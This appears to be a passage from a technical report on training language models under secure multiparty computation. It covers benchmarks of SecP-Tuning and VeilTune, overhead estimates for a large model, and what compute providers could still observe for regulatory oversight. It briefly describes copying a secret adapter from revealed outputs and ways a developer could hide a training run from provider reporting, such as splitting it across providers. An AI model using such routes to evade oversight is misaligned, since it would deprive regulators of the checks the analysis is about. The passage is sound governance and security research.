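*SecP-Tuning* keeps the whole model secret. It uses RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights. The model owner and the data owner split the weights and the texts into shares and give them to two servers that don't collude, so neither server can read the weights or the texts. Only the data owner sees the model's predictions and the prompt, a short list of numbers that the method adjusts.

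This protection suits a developer that owns both the model and the data, because the provider's servers hold only shares. The developer's own machine would need to do little work. On the film reviews, the data owner uploads 12 KB and downloads 0.5 KB per query.

Tuning a small number of values doesn't save much by itself. The prompt enters at the first layer, so the servers have to carry the error back through all 24 layers to calculate its gradient. They still have to do almost the whole backward pass, and only the update takes less work. Measurements of one step show this, using 512-token texts, a 50-token prompt and a network speed of 3 gigabits per second.

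| What the servers do | Forward pass | Backward pass | Update | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune all the weights | 216 s | 555 s | 21 s | 971 GB |
| Tune the prompt with a backward pass | 273 s | 605 s | 4 s | 1,116 GB |
| Tune the prompt without a backward pass | 174 s | none | 0.1 s | 205 GB |
| The same, with faster attention | 54 s | none | 0.1 s | 57 GB |

Tuning the prompt with a backward pass was slower than tuning all the weights, because the prompt makes the input longer. Without the backward pass, a step of prompt tuning was about 4.5 times faster than a step of tuning all the weights, and the faster attention made it another 3.2 times faster.

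*SecP-Tuning* reports a total of 652 seconds for tuning all the weights, but the three stages add up to 792 seconds. The 652 is probably a misprint, because the higher total also matches the paper's statement that the backward pass and the update take 73% of the time. With the higher total, the overall speedup is about 14, not the 12 stated in the paper.

The reported traffic is more than the stated network speeds allow. The last version reportedly sent 57 GB in 55 seconds, but a network of 3 gigabits per second can carry at most about 41 GB in that time, counting both directions. At 200 megabits per second, the same step took 103 seconds, in which the network could have carried only 5 GB. Either some of these figures are wrong or the speed limit did not apply to all of the traffic.

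The times for complete training runs don't have this problem and are more useful to a developer. Fine-tuning on film reviews took 8.8 hours and 14.2 TB of communication with *SecP-Tuning*, compared with 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB for tuning all the weights. This is 7.5 times faster, about half the speedup for single steps. One reason is probably that *SecP-Tuning* works by trial and error, so it needs more attempts. The texts were also much shorter than 512 tokens, so the faster attention saved less time.

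With 16 training examples per category, *SecP-Tuning* was more accurate than tuning all the weights on film reviews (88.1% versus 85.4%), but less accurate on news articles (81.3% versus 86.4%) and on restaurant and business reviews (85.2% versus 91.8%).

### Bringing the backward pass back

Xie and colleagues argue that avoiding the backward pass adds more overhead than it saves. Their system, VeilTune, also fine-tunes RoBERTa-large, but it runs the forward pass, the backward pass and the Adam update on shares. They describe it as the first protocol to fine-tune a finished language model with the entire backward pass under MPC.

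Protecting much less of the model keeps the work manageable. The original weights of RoBERTa-large are public, and only the weights of an adapter are secret. The adapter is a set of small matrices whose output is added to that of the original weights. It has about 131,000 trainable values and sits in the last eight of the 24 layers. The data owner runs the first 16 layers in plaintext on its own machine, and the two parties run the rest under MPC. The backward pass covers only eight layers, and multiplying a share by a public weight requires no communication.

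The two parties are the data owner and the adapter's owner, and the protocol hides each one's secrets from the other. Xie and colleagues wanted this because earlier methods let the data owner see intermediate results, which they showed could be used to copy the adapter. When a system revealed the output of the adapted layers, they needed only one batch of 32 texts to build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. When they adapted *SecP-Tuning*'s method to train an adapter, they could build a copy from the predictions it reveals that agreed with the original on 94.3%, although the attacker had to add public sentences to the batch. This attack doesn't threaten a developer that owns both the model and the data, because it would only be copying its own model.

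With a batch of 32 film reviews, one VeilTune step took 59.6 seconds and used 25.9 GB of communication per party. Each party had an A100 graphics chip, and the network ran at 3 gigabits per second.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Traffic per party |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying tables, forward pass | 4.9 | 0.7 GB |
| Softmax | 8.4 | 3.1 GB |
| GELU | 26.5 | 15.3 GB |
| Normalisation | 3.8 | 0.6 GB |
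| Backward pass | 9.5 | 2.9 GB |
| Adam update | 6.3 | 3.3 GB |

VeilTune's backward pass took much less time than its forward pass, whereas *SecP-Tuning* measured a backward pass more than twice as long as the forward pass. VeilTune saves the results of the nonlinear operations during the forward pass and reuses them in the backward pass, which therefore consists only of multiplications. Many of these are by public weights, which is faster than multiplying by secret ones. A developer that wanted to hide all the weights could still reuse the saved results, but would have to do the slower multiplications.

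The update has low overhead only because the adapter is so small. Each step used 3.3 GB of traffic to update the adapter's 131,000 values, or about 25 KB per value.

A complete run on the film reviews took 150 steps, 2.5 hours and 3.9 TB of communication per party. That is 3.5 times faster than *SecP-Tuning* and 26 times faster than tuning all the weights under MPC. Xie and colleagues took both comparison times from the *SecP-Tuning* paper instead of rerunning the methods. They also assume a trusted dealer, and their own times exclude preprocessing, which adds about a quarter to the traffic.

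VeilTune did better mainly because it needs fewer steps. *SecP-Tuning* tries 20 prompts per step for up to 400 steps, or up to 8,000 forward passes. Xie and colleagues also tested another method that avoids the backward pass by running the model twice per step with slightly different weights and comparing the losses. It needed 929 steps to get close to its final accuracy, while Adam needed 58. Each step also sent more data than a step with Adam, so the method would need about 24 times as much communication overall.

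The film review task used only 32 training examples, averaging 17 tokens each, and the model trained on them repeatedly. Over the whole run, VeilTune processed about 82,000 tokens, or nine per second. Steps took longer with longer texts. When reviews averaged 100 tokens, a step took 283 seconds and 137 GB.

VeilTune also shows how much damage occasional failures of local truncation can do. The parties check, on shares, whether any gradient is implausibly large, and if so they skip the update without learning that they skipped it. They skipped about 10% of the steps on the film reviews, about 40% on two tasks with longer texts, and half on the task with the longest texts. When Xie and colleagues turned this check off on one task, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

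With the check, VeilTune stayed within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of plaintext training. But the share of bad steps grows with the number of truncations, so almost every step would probably contain a failure in a much larger model with longer texts. Skipping bad steps would then no longer work, and the parties would need one of the more accurate truncation methods.

### The systems side by side

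The table below gives no overhead factor for the three systems that fine-tune language models, because their developers compared them with other MPC methods and did not report how long the same job takes in plaintext. CRYPTGPU's 2021 factor is therefore still the most useful one for training, even though it was measured on small image recognition networks and old chips.

| System | Year | Model size | Parties | Adversary | Network | Overhead factor |
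|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureML | 2017 | Linear models and small networks | 2 | Honest but curious | – | – |
| FALCON, as timed by Tan and colleagues | 2020 | Reduced AlexNet, under 61 million weights | 3 | Honest but curious or active | Local, 9.3 gigabits per second | About 42,000 (processors against a graphics chip) |
| CRYPTGPU | 2021 | Reduced AlexNet, under 61 million weights | 3 | Honest but curious | Local, 10 gigabits per second | About 1,140 (three chips against one) |
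| PriFFT by You and colleagues | 2025 | 340 million weights, with only the last layers under MPC | 2 | Honest but curious | Local, 2.5 gigabits per second | – |
| *SecP-Tuning* | 2025 | 355 million weights, all under MPC | 2 and a dealer | Honest but curious | Local, 3 gigabits per second | – |
| VeilTune by Xie and colleagues | 2026 | 355 million weights, with 8 of 24 layers under MPC | 2 and a dealer | Honest but curious | Local, 3 gigabits per second | – |

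## What the overhead would mean for a large language model

Since nobody has trained a large language model from scratch under MPC, its overhead has to be estimated. Pentyala and colleagues write the running time of an MPC protocol, leaving out preprocessing, as a sum of three terms:

time ≈ computing + rounds × delay + data sent ÷ bandwidth

The times below are our own estimates, based on the sizes of the tables in a model, and no experiment has confirmed them. If each party can send one terabyte per second to the others, sending the results of the multiplications by weights would take about 40 years, and nonlinear operations could raise the total to about 2,000 years. If the parties' data centres stood side by side, with a fast link for every chip, the run would still take four or five years, compared with about a week in plaintext.

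### The example model

A transformer with a width of 8,192 represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. In a standard design, attention uses four tables of weights per layer, each with 8,192 rows and columns. The part of the layer that processes each token separately uses two tables, each four times as large. This makes 12 × 8,192² weights per layer, or about 64 billion in a model with 80 layers.

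Training uses every weight three times per token, once in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes six operations per weight per token. With 64 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the plaintext run takes 6 × 64 billion × 15 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, lists Llama-3 70B at just under 10^25 operations. The plaintext run would take about seven and a half days on 10,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips running at 40% of their listed speed.

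### Traffic from the weights

In the three-party scheme that Tan and colleagues use, each party sends 8 bytes for every entry in the result of a matrix multiplication, no matter how many multiplications it took to compute that entry. The table counts these entries for one token in one layer, as multiples of the model's width.

| Multiplication by weights | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
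| Attention: the three lists that tokens use to find and combine information | 3 | 1 |
| Attention: output | 1 | 1 |
| Per-token part: expansion to four times the width | 4 | 1 |
| Per-token part: return to the normal width | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

The backward pass needs only one list in the first row because each party can add up its three results before sending anything.

Each party thus sends 16 × 8,192 × 8 bytes per layer, which is about 1 MB, or 84 MB per token for all 80 layers. The parties also send the gradients of the weights, but only once per batch. With 16 million tokens per batch, this adds 0.03 MB per token.

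To train on 15 trillion tokens, each party sends 1.3 × 10^21 bytes. At one terabyte per second, 800 times the speed of the network in Tan and colleagues' tests, this takes 40 years. At $0.02 per gigabyte, the Amazon price that Huang and colleagues use, sending the data costs about $25 billion per party, or $75 billion for all three.

### What the 40 years leave out

This count leaves out nonlinear operations, attention scores, truncation and the Adam update, all of which add traffic. The next table gives rough sizes for most of these. It assumes 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and texts of 8,192 tokens, so each token is compared with 4,096 earlier tokens on average.

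| Source of traffic | Per token and party |
|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 84 MB |
| Attention scores and their gradients | 340 MB |
| Exponentials in softmax, with nine squarings per score | 1,500 MB |
| Activation function, if it is GELU | 2,400 MB |
| Adam update, with 16 million tokens per batch | 100 MB |
| Total | About 4,400 MB |

The attention scores account for so much of the communication because there are 64 × 4,096, or about 262,000, for every token in every layer, which is 32 times the model's width. The parties calculate the scores in the forward pass and their gradients in the backward pass. They also have to calculate an exponential for each score, which takes nine squarings with Tan and colleagues' method, and they send another 8 bytes for each squaring. Finding the largest score and dividing would add more.

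The figures for GELU and Adam come from Xie and colleagues' measurements. Their GELU traffic works out to about 0.9 KB per value, and the example model has 32,768 such values per token in each layer. Attention accounts for a larger share of the traffic in longer texts. Across their four tasks, as the average length rose from 17 to 100 tokens, GELU traffic grew about fivefold, while traffic for softmax, which is part of attention, grew tenfold.

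The total is about 50 times the traffic from the weights alone. At one terabyte per second, sending it would take about 2,000 years. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the table combines a three-party method with rates from a two-party system, and a protocol designed for the whole job could send less data. But the estimate also leaves out truncation. If truncating a result required sending just one more number per entry, that would double the 84 MB.

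A few design choices lower the total instead. For example, many recent models let several attention heads share some of their lists, which shrinks two of the three forward results in the first row of the earlier table. But this saves at most about 0.13 MB of the roughly 55 MB per token in each layer.

### Delay, distance and price

The parties also have to wait for one another's messages. Xie and colleagues' training step takes 1,208 rounds of communication for eight layers, not counting the update, so 80 layers would take about 12,000. At 16 million tokens per batch, the run has about 940,000 steps. The parties must run these steps one after another because each uses the weights from the one before.

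If a message takes 35 milliseconds to reach another party, the waiting adds up to more than 12 years. If it takes 0.01 milliseconds, as between neighbouring buildings, the total is about a day. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond some size they no longer help the model learn faster.

Huang and colleagues (April 2026) examined the effects of distance and price more closely, though they measured inference, not training, on models no larger than BERT-base. They ran both parties on one machine with separate graphics chips, counted the communication rounds and the data sent, and calculated how long the messages would take on five networks. A round trip took 70 milliseconds on their long-distance networks, compared with 0.02 milliseconds on their local ones.

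Processing many inputs at once raised throughput because the inputs share the same rounds of communication. With binary conversion on the fastest long-distance network, going from one input to 128 increased the inputs processed per second by a factor of 51 for BERT-base and 29 for the image model ResNet-50. Function secret sharing gained less because it needs fewer rounds. Its throughput rose by a factor of 25 for BERT-base and 16 for ResNet-50, or 6.4 and 4.3 with preprocessing included.

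Large batches also made distance matter less. With one input at a time, binary conversion was 35 to 424 times slower over the fast long-distance network than over the equally fast local one. With large batches, it was 1.34 to 5.58 times slower.

But both of those networks carried 50 GB per second. On a long-distance network with 70 MB per second, BERT-base with binary conversion processed 0.017 texts per second instead of 0.28, even with large batches. Huang and colleagues conclude that once batches are large enough, the amount of data matters more than the number of rounds. This is also true of the example run, where sending one batch's results from the multiplications by weights takes 22 minutes at one terabyte per second and waiting for messages takes about 7 minutes.

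They also found that the monetary cost of MPC depends mainly on how much data the parties send, because cloud companies charge by volume. A faster connection can even cost more, because Amazon also charges for the port. In their calculations, a machine with one graphics chip costs about $0.001 per second, so a second of computing costs as much as sending 50 MB. The weights alone generate more traffic than that for a single token. At the same rate, the chips for the whole plaintext run would cost about $6.4 million. A B200 probably costs more to rent than the older chip this price is based on, but even at several times the rate, the $25 billion for data transfer would be hundreds of times the cost of the chips.

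That price applies to data leaving a public cloud. If the parties built data centres next to each other, as Liu and colleagues propose, they could lay their own cables and pay nothing per gigabyte. NVIDIA lists 0.8 terabytes per second of network capacity for a board of eight B200 chips. If half of this is available for sending, 10,000 chips could send 500 terabytes per second. The traffic from the weights would then take 29 days instead of 40 years, and the total traffic, which is 50 times larger, would take about four years. These estimates are optimistic, because the chips also need the network to exchange data with other chips belonging to the same party.

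### How much extra arithmetic

A faster network does not speed up the computation itself. For every matrix multiplication in plaintext, each party in Tan and colleagues' system does three, and splits each of those into ten slower multiplications in 64-bit floating point.

With 8-bit pieces, a party would do 3 × 36 = 108 multiplications instead of 30, but on much faster units. *VIPIR* (2026), a paper on looking up database entries privately, reports that NVIDIA's H100 NVL reaches 30 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit integer arithmetic and 1,670 trillion on its special 8-bit units. *VIPIR* also splits wide integers into 8-bit pieces to use these units.

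Newer chips have much less capacity for 8-bit integer arithmetic. NVIDIA's listed speeds imply that the B300, the B200's successor, does it at about a twenty-fourth of the B200's speed. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), a paper on high-precision arithmetic on AI chips, gives a similar figure for this generation, about 166 trillion operations per second. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) explains that 8-bit floating-point units are replacing the integer ones.

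These floating-point units could also multiply the shares. In the more precise of the two common 8-bit formats, a chip can represent every whole number up to 16 exactly, so a party could split each share into sixteen 4-bit pieces. By the same reasoning as before, that takes 136 multiplications instead of 36, or 408 for all three tables.

Speeds in the table are for one chip, in trillions of operations per second, and are calculated from NVIDIA's specifications. The number in brackets is how many times slower a party would be than a plaintext run on the same number of chips.

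| Chip | 16-bit floating point (plaintext) | 64-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2,250 | 37 (1,800) | 4,500 (54) | 4,500 (204) |
| B300 | 2,250 | 1.25 (54,000) | 190 (1,300) | 4,500 (204) |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 33 (3,600) | 250 (1,700) | 17,500 (93) |

For example, the B200 does 8-bit integer arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, so 108 integer multiplications take 54 times as long as one floating-point multiplication in plaintext. All three parties do this work, so the run uses at least 162 times as much chip time as it would in plaintext. The lowest slowdown per party is 204 times on the B300 and 93 times on Rubin, the next generation.

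These are lower bounds for this method because they leave out splitting the shares, recombining the results and all the computing for nonlinear operations. The last column is the least certain. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* showed that 8-bit floating-point units can produce accurate 64-bit floating-point results, but calculations on shares must be exact to the last digit.

With 10,000 B200 chips per party, the arithmetic would take about 13 months. If the parties had neighbouring data centres and computed while messages were in transit, the run would last the four years that the traffic takes. The overhead factor would be about 200, or 600 counting all three parties' chips.

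### Why a small model's overhead factor misleads

Multiplying the plaintext time by about 1,140, the factor that Tan and colleagues' timings imply for a small image model, would be simpler but unreliable, because that factor combines computing, waiting and sending in proportions that apply only to that model, those chips and that network. This method would turn seven and a half days into 23 years.

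Wider models do more arithmetic per byte of traffic. The numbers of rows and columns in the tables of weights are proportional to the model's width, so doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic per token. The traffic only doubles, because the results of the multiplications become twice as long. The example model performs about 4,600 plaintext operations for each byte of traffic from the weights. At a width of 1,024, as in the model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned, the figure would be only about 580.

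*Agora* (2026), a paper on training language models in plaintext over the internet, makes the same observation about computers that each hold a few layers. Doubling the width doubles the data they exchange and quadruples the computing, so each unit of computing needs half the bandwidth. But those computers send data only between one computer's last layer and the next computer's first, whereas the parties in MPC send data several times within every layer, so adding layers increases the traffic as well as the arithmetic.

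A slowdown factor measured on a small model can therefore exaggerate how much communication slows down a large one. The extra arithmetic does not shrink in the same way, because every multiplication of tables still becomes 108 or 408 multiplications of pieces, however large the tables are. The Adam update does not benefit from width either, because its traffic grows with the number of weights.

Applying the old factor to 10,000 chips also assumes that each has a network connection of 1.25 GB per second, as in Tan and colleagues' tests, or 12.5 terabytes per second in total. Their method relied on 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, in which the B300 is about 30 times slower than the older B200. The same software could therefore have a much higher overhead factor on the B300, even though the B300 is better for plaintext training.

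### A run of frontier size

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 86 times as many as the example. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020.

Traffic would grow more slowly than arithmetic. If a developer doubles both the width and the number of layers, the model has eight times as many weights, and training it on eight times as much text takes 64 times as much arithmetic. The traffic from the weights grows by a factor of only 32, because there is eight times as much text and each token goes through twice as many layers, with lists twice as long. At this rate, 86 times as much arithmetic means about 41 times as much traffic.

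At one terabyte per second, sending the traffic from the weights alone would take about 1,600 years. With 100,000 B200 chips per party in neighbouring data centres, sending all the traffic in the earlier table would take about 17 years, and the arithmetic would take nine and a half. The plaintext run would take about two months on the same number of chips. Communication would take less than twice as long as the arithmetic, compared with almost four times as long in the smaller example.

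### What would bring the estimate down

Better networks reduce the time spent sending and waiting. Liu and colleagues estimate that moving from a long-distance network to a fast local one could make MPC up to a thousand times faster. They attribute a factor of ten to the change of network, a second ten to software designed for it, and a third to more processor cores and better-equipped servers. They measured the second factor by multiplying a table of about a million numbers by a list, but the third is a projection. Their software used one processor core per party, so a system that already keeps thousands of graphics chips busy would gain less from the third factor.

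The outlook is worse if the data centres are far apart. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that computing speeds have improved much faster than delays on long-distance networks, and they expect this to continue. If it does, faster chips would mostly spend more of their time waiting for data to cross the network.

The speed of MPC's arithmetic depends on how fast chips can multiply small whole numbers exactly. Chip makers design for plaintext AI, so MPC benefits only when the formats they choose happen to suit it. The B200's 8-bit integer units suit it, but the B300 has far fewer of them. Rubin's fast 8-bit floating-point units could make up for much of the loss if the method with 4-bit pieces works for shares.

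Protocols can reduce both the arithmetic and the traffic. In the earlier three-party example, party 1 calculated 17 × 60 + 88 × 60 + 17 × 9. It could instead add 17 and 88 first and calculate 105 × 60 + 17 × 9, which gives the same result with two multiplications instead of three. Doing the same with tables would cut the B200's factor from 54 to 36.

A modulus of 2^32 instead of 2^64 would save more. Messages would be half as long, and multiplying two tables would take ten multiplications of 8-bit pieces instead of 36. But Tan and colleagues found that a deep image model needs at least 15 fractional bits to keep its average error below 1%, which leaves too little room for products in 32 bits. They expect training to need even more precision. A developer could still use shorter numbers for some steps. Xie and colleagues do this for comparisons whose inputs they know to be small, reducing the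 traffic per comparison by more than half with 32-bit shares and by about four fifths with 16-bit shares.

*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes another method, which packs several secret numbers into one share. The parties can then multiply several pairs of tables at once by multiplying a single packed pair. This requires more parties for the same protection against collusion, and each extra one would have to be another company with a large data centre. The packed shares also use a prime modulus, which graphics chips handle poorly. Tan and colleagues found that reducing numbers modulo a prime took about 40 times as long as adding them.

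The largest savings in traffic would come from changing the model. Pentyala and colleagues advise designers to count comparisons instead of weights, because a model with many weights can still be fast under MPC if few secret values need nonlinear operations. Their model for predicting how drugs bind to proteins is as accurate as the one it replaced, with less than a quarter of the weights.

In the example model, replacing GELU with ReLU would cut the activation function's traffic from 2,400 MB per token to about 105. This assumes Pentyala and colleagues' ReLU, which uses function secret sharing and sends 40 bytes per value, not counting preprocessing. Limiting texts to 1,024 tokens would cut the traffic for attention scores and exponentials to an eighth. Together, these changes would reduce the total from about 4,400 MB per token to 520.

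Between neighbouring data centres with 10,000 B200 chips each, sending that much data would take about six months. The arithmetic would take longer, nine months even with two multiplications instead of three. The developer would wait nine months for a model that handles only short texts, while plaintext training on a third of the chips would take about a week.

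## What the provider would still see, and what that means for oversight

If a developer accepted the overhead, MPC would hide the training data, weights, gradients and all intermediate values from the providers. The providers would still know who the customer is and how much hardware it uses. In standard protocols, they would also know the model's design.

### What MPC hides

The provider would still see the program, because the parties need it in readable form, and the size of each table, because a share of a table has as many rows and columns as the table itself. The provider learns the rest of what it sees from its own bills and meters. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect most of this information to charge customers and keep the machines running.

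| Part of the training run | Visible to the provider? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, weights, gradients, intermediate values | No | The provider holds only shares |
| Customer's identity and means of payment | Yes | Contract and billing |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Billing |
| Power use and volume of traffic | Yes | The provider's own meters and network |
| Architecture of the model | Yes, in standard protocols | Sizes of the tables |
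| Training method, batch size, number of steps | Yes, in standard protocols | The program |

In the example run, a provider could work out the number of weights from the table sizes, and the length of the training text from the batch size and the number of steps. It would also notice if the developer went back to an earlier checkpoint, which usually means something has gone wrong.

A competitor would find all this useful. Heim and colleagues want security measures to cover a model's architecture and algorithmic innovations as well as its weights, but standard MPC doesn't protect the architecture or the innovations. A developer could disguise the design by padding the tables with zeros, but larger tables take more arithmetic. Cryptographers can also hide the program itself by having the parties run a general-purpose program that takes the real one as a secret input, but that adds even more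 computation.

### What the finished model gives away

MPC provides input privacy but not output privacy, in the terms used by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Output privacy limits what the result reveals about the inputs. A language model may repeat passages of its training text word for word, whether it was trained in plaintext or on shares.

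Differential privacy limits this kind of leak. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller ε is, the less the finished model can depend on any one record. If an attacker is initially 50% sure that the training data include a certain record, studying the model can make them at most 73% sure when ε is 1, and at most 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1.

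The usual method caps the size of each training example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. If the cap is 1 and two examples have gradients of size 6 and 0.5, they count as 1 and 0.5. Leaving out either example then changes the total by at most 1, and noise much larger than 1 hides the change. The noise tends to make the model less accurate. Under MPC, the parties would have to measure and cap every example's gradient on shares, which takes extra multiplications and comparisons. They would also have to generate the noise together, so that no party knows all of it.

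Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee for facts that appear in many records. If 1,000 documents contain the same fact, ε, the limit on privacy loss, is up to 1,000 times larger for that fact. Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights. A developer may not need differential privacy if it owns its data and never gives the provider access to the finished model.

### Four roles for compute providers

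In March 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. The proposal is meant to cover the few customers that train or run the most advanced models.

| Role | What the provider would do | Under MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the machines, weights and data | Still needed, but one break-in no longer exposes the weights |
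| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their hardware use | Hardly changes |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what kind of job it runs and how much computing it uses | Possible, except for checks on the data |
| Enforcer | Cut off customers that break the rules | Possible for whole accounts |

Heim and colleagues judge that providers' usual security measures stop opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced experts. MPC would add protection against the experts. Record keeping would work much as before, because the provider mainly needs names and usage figures to give governments an overview of AI development, link models to real customers and help investigators after an incident.

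MPC affects verification most. The provider can still check the customer's identity, but it would find it harder to recognise a training run from the outside. Ordinary large-scale training typically involves tens of thousands of chips in steady use, regular traffic between machines and little traffic with the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that used such measurements to identify which of ten architectures an AI job used, with 95% accuracy. They caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high, because a false alarm could lead to an innocent customer being reported to a regulator.

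Training under MPC would not fit the pattern, because the machines exchange enormous amounts of data with other companies' data centres and multiply whole numbers instead of the usual floating-point ones. Heim and colleagues mention unusual number formats as a way to disguise training, though they think the lost efficiency might make this too expensive. But a provider that takes part in the protocol can tell that the program is training a model, because it can see that the program includes a backward pass and a weight update.

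The provider could not tell, however, whether the training started from scratch. The starting weights arrive as shares, so they look the same whether they are random numbers or a model the developer already trained elsewhere. A developer could split a large run among several providers, one after another, to stay below a reporting threshold, and MPC would hide the connection between the pieces. But MPC takes hundreds of times as much chip time, so a developer that wanted to avoid attention would be unlikely to choose it.

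Heim and colleagues also consider it impossible today to check the details of a job, such as which dataset the developer used, unless the provider looks at the customer's code and data. Under MPC, looking at one provider's machines would reveal the model's architecture but not the data.

Any party can stop the run by switching off its machines, so a run with three providers gives three companies, and possibly three governments, that power. In Tan and colleagues' scheme, however, the other two providers would still hold all the shares between them, so the developer could find a replacement and continue from the last checkpoint. A provider could not refuse one kind of model, such as one trained on virus genomes, because it would not know which customers were training one.

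### Counting computing from chip-hours

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours of use and an assumed rate of utilisation. Because the customer may have run several jobs, this is an upper limit for any one of them. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. (At the chip's listed 16-bit speed, about 38,000 would be enough.)

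The upper limit would still hold under MPC, but it would be far too high to be useful. The table shows three ways to count the example run, assuming, as estimated earlier, that three neighbouring providers each used 10,000 B200 chips for about four years.

| Method | Operations counted at each provider |
|---|---|
| From the program: 6 × weights × tokens | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Operations the chips perform, with 8-bit pieces | At least 6.3 × 10^26 |
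| From chip-hours, at 40% utilisation | 1.1 × 10^27 |

The compute estimated from chip-hours is more than twice that of the largest known training run, although the model is fairly modest. A regulator that added up all three providers' reports would get a figure three times as high. The regulator could divide by the overhead factor, but that factor depends on the protocol, the chips and the network.

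Counting the computing from the program is simpler and more accurate. Providers typically can't inspect customers' code today, so a provider that ran an MPC program could count the computing more precisely than it does now, if its contract allowed this.

### What American rules require

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the government to make providers report foreign customers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to carry out the order, but the rule never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would have required providers to check foreign customers' identities and report any large training run that could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have covered the customer, the dates, the type of chip, the security of the weights and the estimated number of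 operations, but not the data or the weights themselves.

The proposal counted both integer and floating-point operations. Under a literal reading, the example run would have counted as 6.3 × 10^26 operations per provider, well above the order's threshold, although the same run in plaintext needs less than a tenth of the threshold.

Providers would only have had to report what they had "knowledge" of. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that this included being aware that something was highly probable, and that the government could infer such awareness from wilful blindness. A provider that ran the program on thousands of chips could hardly deny knowing about a large training run, but it might honestly not know what the model could do. In one of the Department of Commerce's examples, a company training a model for a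 foreign customer discovers during the work that the model is more capable than planned, and must then report it. A provider that held only shares would not discover this on its own.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from China, Macau and other places under American arms embargoes from renting large numbers of advanced chips abroad. Anyone sending such chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give these companies significant computing power. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

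According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A B200 has 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 units, so the threshold is about 333 B200s. The rule counts the capacity of the chips, not the operations in a training run, so MPC would not distort the count. But a customer using MPC would need more chips for the same model, so they would cross the threshold with a much smaller model.

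Morrison Foerster says the threshold also applies to linked data centres, which share resources and work as a single unit. It is unclear whether this would include the data centres of rival companies that run an MPC protocol together.

The type of job can also matter, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. A provider that relied on this exemption would probably need evidence of what its customer was running. The model's architecture, which MPC leaves visible, could be part of that evidence.

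The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on exporting chips to China, also focuses on customers. As published in the Federal Register, it requires the chips' recipient to screen remote users and the license applicant to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. None of these American rules requires a provider to know what data its customers train on.

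### How much a provider should see

The best argument for letting providers see more of a training run is that its size is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A small model trained on virus genomes could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, which is one reason Heim and colleagues suggest considering training data and architecture as well.

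Developers could report these things themselves, but they have commercial reasons to leave some out. The 2023 executive order required them to disclose whether they had used biological sequence data and how their models had performed in safety tests, but it did not specify how anyone would check the answers. Providers are well placed to check because there are only a few large ones and they already control the machines. This argument is weaker when a provider owns part of the developer. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports.

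The best argument for confidentiality is that if a provider can read the weights for a regulator, a hacker who breaks into the provider may be able to read them too. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, where the regulator couldn't monitor it, so keeping the weights secret also helps oversight.

Customers may also fear government surveillance. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services, and American surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Developers that don't trust a provider's government could move to countries with weaker rules and less oversight.

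Heim and colleagues themselves call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and providers don't normally look at either. MPC would therefore take little away from current oversight. But governments would lose a power they could now use if needed, which is to have a court order a single provider to examine a suspicious training run. Under MPC, the court would need the shares of several providers, some of which might be in other countries.

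### Revealing only agreed facts

Bluemke and colleagues argue that cryptography can reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. Under the name structured transparency, they propose deciding who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and then using technology to enforce the decision. They identify four obstacles:

- **Copying:** a regulator that receives a model can pass it on.
- **Bundling:** a driver's licence proves a customer's age to a barman but also shows him her address.
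- **Editing:** a developer could alter its data before handing it over.
- **Recursive oversight:** an inspector who sees everything needs another inspector to watch over him.

MPC could help with all four. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer is training on any of 1,000 dangerous genetic sequences.

1. The regulator splits its list into shares and gives them to the parties, which can't read it.
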